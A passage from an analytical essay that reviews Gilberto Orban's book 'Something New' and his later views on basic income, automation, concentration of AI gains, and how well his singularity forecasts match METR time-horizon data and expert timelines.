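A citizen's income would address lost pay directly, whatever caused the loss. But paying $1,000 a month to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, around 45% of federal spending in 2025. The net cost would be lower, because the government could tax much of the money back from people who didn't need it.

King told Orban that in some 70 trials, people on a basic income had started businesses at three times the usual rate. A large American experiment by Vivalt and colleagues, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), gives reason for caution. It compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50. Those on the larger payment became more interested in starting a business, but they worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Critics of basic income see the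 reduction in work as a drawback. Orban might welcome it, since he wants work to matter less, but somebody still has to produce the wealth that funds a basic income.

King also worried that a basic income would create a permanent lower class living "on basic". Orban replied that he was not an economist and that people should keep fixing flaws in the present system. He was more forceful about dignity, calling it "laughably offensive" to expect truckers to become web developers and condemning an American social contract that values people only by their economic output. Money alone would not fix that, because a former driver could have enough to live on and still feel useless.

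In 2016 Orban went further and proposed that people who cannot adapt, or who choose to stop trying, should have a right to go on living in the changed world. He thought change that once took generations now happens within one lifetime. As an example of what happens when the powerful ignore such a right, he said that settlers had killed all the American Indians. That is false, since millions of Native Americans are alive today, but the history of killing and dispossession supports his underlying point.

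This right is one of Orban's more original ideas, but he left it vague. It might guarantee only an income and protection from harm. It might also require banks to keep taking cash and hospitals to keep human doctors, and everyone else would then have to pay for these older ways of doing things. The right would matter a good deal in the hybrid civilisation that Orban predicts, where some people will refuse to merge with machines.

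He later defended help for struggling people on more practical grounds. In the Lombardy interview he said the only alternative to finding everyone a role was a bloody revolution, and he told King that if optimists ignore people's anguish, so many of those people will turn radical that they will stop technological progress. Fear of unrest may persuade politicians, but it protects people less than a right would, because those who are too few or too old to threaten anybody would get nothing from it.

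### Will the jobs disappear?

Orban has become more optimistic in tone since 2016, though his tone seems to depend as much on his audience as on the date. In the Lombardy interview he still expected automation to remove jobs, but he called "unemployed" a "racist epithet" because it defines people only by their economic output. The word has nothing to do with race, and governments need some way to count people who want work and can't find it.

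Orban was just as blunt with King in spring 2024. But in June he wrote the preface to Kurzweil's book that Apogeo published, and there he was more cheerful about the loss of the same trucking jobs. He wrote that many occupations will disappear, but that people will soon agree trucks should drive themselves because tired drivers cause accidents, and that new jobs will grow in proportion to the economy. He was introducing an optimistic book by a friend, so he had reason to stress the benefits. Fewer crashes would be a real benefit, but they wouldn't help drivers find other work.

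Orban went further in his September 2025 keynote in Dubai, *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI and Robots*. He said that the economy is not zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain need not be another's loss, and that "Everyone who talks about jobs disappearing misunderstands this." Taken literally, that criticism applies to what Orban himself said in 2016. It also seems inconsistent with the rest of the keynote, in which he imagined a father explaining "We called them employees!" to a teenager who cannot believe that people once gave orders to other people.

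Orban may have meant that jobs will disappear without leaving people worse off. That reading fits the 2016 interview, but it holds only if something like a new social contract shares out the gains, because economic growth does not do so automatically. For example, if output rises from 100 to 150 while labour's share falls from 60% to 35%, workers' total income drops from 60 to 52.5.

In 2016 Orban saw that somebody has to arrange the sharing. In the keynote he still called for a broad conversation about the shape of society, but he criticised people who want to tax billionaires out of existence. A government could tax the rich heavily without going that far, but he did not say what level of tax he would accept or how else to pay for a citizen's income.

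### Who gets the gains?

In 2024, King warned Orban of "digital feudalism", in which a few owners capture most of the wealth from AI. Orban had earlier told a listener who worried about elites that AI tools have "zero barrier to entry", and that anyone who was online and curious enough to watch was already part of the elite. In the Lombardy interview, he had similarly argued that new technology starts out expensive and then spreads. The first mobile phones were heavy luxuries, he said, but he had since seen homeless people sending emails from smartphones.

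Prices do often fall like this, and buyers gain, but using a technology is different from owning it. A trucker can use a chatbot for free and still have no share in the company whose software drives the truck. Aurora plans to charge haulage firms at least 85 cents a mile for its driving system. Some of the money that once paid drivers will go to Aurora, and some may reach shoppers through cheaper freight. The driver loses a wage and gains, at most, cheaper goods. Orban's example of the homeless person with a smartphone is even weaker, because cheap technology has not solved that person's main problem.

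In *Ten Years Later*, posted three months after the Dubai keynote, Orban conceded much of this. He said that the concentration of capital, which the book had largely set aside, is now central to any serious discussion of AI. He added that a new book would treat power as a consequence of how organisations deploy AI and of their incentives, whatever anyone intends. On that view, cheap access cannot determine who gains, because the owners' incentives stay the same however many people use the product.

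## How was the book received, and how have its forecasts held up?

Few people seem to have read *Something New*, and almost nobody has written about it. On Goodreads, it has no written reviews and only three ratings (two of five stars and one of three), too few for the average of 4.3 to mean much. The page covers the Kindle edition, so it probably misses most people who bought the Italian book, but no newspaper or journal seems to have published a critical review of that book either.

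The warmest notice came from Ninja Marketing, which recommended the book in October 2015, before its publication, as a useful tool for opening the mind to the pros and cons of humans evolving alongside AI. The piece is closer to an announcement than a review, since it contains no criticism and ends with "Challenge accepted?" and a winking face.

"La Lettura" brought Orban's ideas to a much larger audience the following May, when it interviewed him before the Turin Book Fair. The interview, which IEET carries, was about space probes, cities and truckers, and the interviewer did not assess the book. Later coverage also offered little assessment. András Érczfalvi, who interviewed Orban on Hungarian radio, had seen one chapter and liked it. The Author Your Brand Show, a podcast on which authors promote their work, discussed the singularity and whether AI can feel empathy, and directed listeners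 to Amazon.

Orban drew harsher criticism in January 2022, when he defended the singularity hypothesis on an Italian mailing list about the internet. One subscriber asked how the singularity differed from the Second Coming, and another complained that nobody could ever prove such hypotheses false. Neither discussed *Something New*, but it is fair to check whether the second complaint applies to the book's forecasts.

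### From Moore's law to a date

Orban's blurb puts the singularity 20 to 30 years away, and his reasoning starts from Moore's law. Doubling every two years gives growth by a factor of 1,024 after 20 years and 32,768 after 30. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the broader claim that technology continues biological evolution and that both speed up. In his preface to Kurzweil's later book for Apogeo, Orban calls the arguments solid.

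The obvious problem is S-curves, in which growth slows as a technology nears its ceiling. In the simplest kind, the growth rate is r × (1 − C/K), where r is the initial rate, C is the current level and K is the ceiling. A technology at 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its initial rate, but has only about three doublings left. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when an old one flattens. That describes the history of computing quite well, but the next replacement may not arrive on time.

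Orban also has to infer intelligence from computing power. Multiplying a chip's transistors by a thousand doesn't multiply its intelligence by a thousand, and Moore's law doesn't show how much computing power strong AI would need. Calculating a date from Moore's law can make the date look more exact than it is. A direct measure of what AI can do would be a better basis for a forecast, but there was no good one in 2015.

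### Is the doubling time shrinking?

In his 2025 keynote in Dubai, Orban said that AI has moved beyond Moore's law because its doubling time is getting shorter. He cited a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, that the abilities of AI agents used to double every seven months and now double every four. Over two years, doubling every seven months gives about 11-fold growth, while doubling every four months gives 64-fold growth.

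METR measures models by their 50% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though the model usually finishes them much sooner.

Orban said the METR results came out two weeks after his own paper on the subject, probably meaning METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from mid-July. Both figures in that post come from METR's original study of March 2025, which Orban's paper cites, so they are not independent confirmation of his paper. METR also wrote only that growth was "possibly accelerating" to a doubling every four months. The new work in the post compared other fields. Horizons in mathematics contests doubled about every three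 months, while those for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, which would give only 2.3-fold growth in two years.

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes that AI is growing faster than exponentially. He calls a technology "jolting" when the third derivative of its capability is positive, meaning that the acceleration of its capability is increasing. But ordinary exponential growth also meets this definition. If capability is e^(kt), with k positive, its third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive. Even t⁴ meets the definition for positive t, although its doubling time keeps getting longer.

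Orban writes that a positive jolt isn't enough to shorten doubling times, and correctly says that the relative growth rate C′/C must be rising. But in the next paragraph he treats a positive jolt as if it were enough, and his method for detecting jolts still tests for a positive third derivative.

Orban has tested the method only on simulated data. With little noise, it caught 95% of the real jolts and wrongly flagged 5% of the other series. With a lot of noise, the figures were 85% and 15%. If 10 technologies in 100 were really jolting, the method would flag 8 or 9 of them in noisy data, along with 13 or 14 that weren't, so most of its alarms would be false. Orban says that tests on real data are still essential.

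A doubling time that shortens several times in a row on comparable tasks would be a sign of faster-than-exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and faster growth is a line that keeps bending upwards. A single bend could just mean that developers found a better training method, after which growth was still exponential but faster.

### What METR's data show

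METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Two years' growth at the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) | 13-fold |
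| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 300-fold |

The doubling times fall in both columns, as Orban would expect. But because the periods overlap, we can't tell from them whether the pace kept rising or rose only once. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated the doubling time separately for each year, at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with 210 historically. The doubling time therefore shortened twice in a row, which is closer to the pattern required by the hypothesis, but the estimates rest on few models and don't closely match METR's figures.

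Some of the speed-up may come from how AI progress is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take them 2 minutes. Steady improvement would therefore raise time horizons quickly across this range and look like acceleration. Leading models crossed the range in the same years that the trend steepened. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025.

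However, the pace didn't drop afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November, which implies a doubling time of under four months since Sonnet 3.7, compared with almost six in the earlier period. The margins of error are wide (170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5), but an easy stretch between two and 30 minutes can't explain a speed-up that continued beyond 30 minutes.

Errors in the human completion times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for them changed doubling times by less than 10%, although a systematic error could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that scales every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

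A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which suggests that AI is getting better at real research more slowly than the chart implies. A constant 33-fold gap would only mean a delay of about 20 months, if horizons double every four months.

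METR's newest results don't settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's earlier task set was already unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that progress on some abilities is still exponential, but that results are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

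METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one leading developer, gives Orban more support. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Orban's paper names this kind of feedback as a cause of jolts. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, doubling times could keep shrinking until something, such as computing power, runs short. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

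AI progress has very probably sped up since 2023, and Orban was right to stress acceleration. No one knows whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, and his third-derivative test couldn't settle the question.

### The forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts in and around the book are much less precise than the jolting hypothesis. Most of them have no date.

| Forecast | Source and date | Position in late 2026 | Score |
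|---|---|---|---|
| A singularity in 20 to 30 years | Orban's blurb, Kindle edition of 2020 | Due between 2035 and 2045 if the count starts in 2015, or 2040 and 2050 if it starts in 2020 | Too early to score |
| Spoken conversation with computers | Ninja Marketing's preview, 2015 | Chatbots hold long spoken conversations | Came true |
| Emotional computing | Ninja Marketing's preview, 2015 | Software guesses feelings from faces and voices, with disputed accuracy | Too vague to score |
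| AI running cities | IEET's translated interview, 2016 | AI handles single services, such as traffic lights | Has not happened, but too vague to call wrong |
| Self-directing space probes | IEET's translated interview, 2016 | Mars rovers plan much of their driving and pick some targets | Partly true |
| Longer lives and cryonics | Ninja Marketing's preview, 2015 | Nobody has revived a frozen person | Too vague to score |

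The one forecast that clearly came true was also the easiest to make. Apple had put its voice assistant, Siri, on phones in 2011, so by 2015 Orban only had to expect it to improve.

Emotional computing is hard to score because recognising a feeling and responding well to it are different skills. A chatbot can write a kind reply to someone who says they are sad without being able to read sadness in a face. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in 2019 that facial movements are an unreliable guide to emotion. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses.

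Orban's forecast about space combined an ordinary prediction of autonomous exploration with an extravagant one of billions of tiny probes pushed by lasers. NASA's Curiosity rover began choosing some of its own targets for laser analysis in 2016, the year of the interview, and its successor Perseverance has done most of its driving with onboard navigation software. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send laser-driven probes to a nearby star, started a month before Orban spoke and has not sent one there.

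City government has changed less. Hangzhou, in China, started using an Alibaba system to adjust its traffic lights in 2016, but that is far short of the city-wide planning Orban had imagined. He set no deadline, so the forecast could still come true. The longest verified human life is still 122 years, a record set in 1997, but Orban gave no date for life extension either, so this doesn't show that his forecast was wrong.

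The singularity forecast gives a period of "20-30 years from now", but the predicted date moves forward whenever a publisher reissues the blurb. Many AI forecasts use a similar timespan. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that more than a third of the AI predictions they had collected put AI's arrival roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. In the "la Lettura" interview Orban said only that the next 20 to 30 years would be "crucial", which almost any outcome would satisfy.

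### How close is strong AI?

The singularity depends on strong AI, so current forecasts of very capable AI are a useful check on Orban's dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. Both dates are a little later than the period Orban's forecast gives when counted from 2015.

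Mathematics has advanced very quickly since then. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human ones, so AI wasn't just searching for them.

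These results don't amount to strong AI in Orban's sense, which requires a system to adapt to many kinds of goals. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the correct ones. They have no such check for whether a research direction is worth pursuing, and METR found models weak at this kind of judgement.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI's mathematical ability will carry over to other fields. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited the advances in mathematics as a major reason for now expecting AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on the subject later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. If strong AI is enough for a singularity, Orban's range of 2035 to 2045 falls between the earliest forecasts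 and the survey medians, which is respectable for a guess from 2015.

### Orban's own verdict

Orban doesn't claim much success as a forecaster. In *Ten Years Later* he says the book's framing has aged better than he expected, but not because "any particular prediction came true". He thinks he asked the right question and anticipated the direction of change, but not its speed or texture. The table supports his modest assessment of the predictions.

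He also points out that scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more data and computing power, were speculative in 2015 and are measurable now. This is a fair excuse for getting dates wrong, but he could have described a city run by AI without knowing those laws. He now values the book as a "time-stamped baseline", a record of what someone could work out before the evidence was available. It would be a better baseline if more of the forecasts had dates.

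Orban now accepts that the change has come gradually. The growth curves gave little reason to expect a sudden break, since a quantity that doubles every four months grows by only about 0.6% a day. His blurb describes the singularity as a "moment", but with gradual change, people in 2045 may still disagree about whether it has happened.
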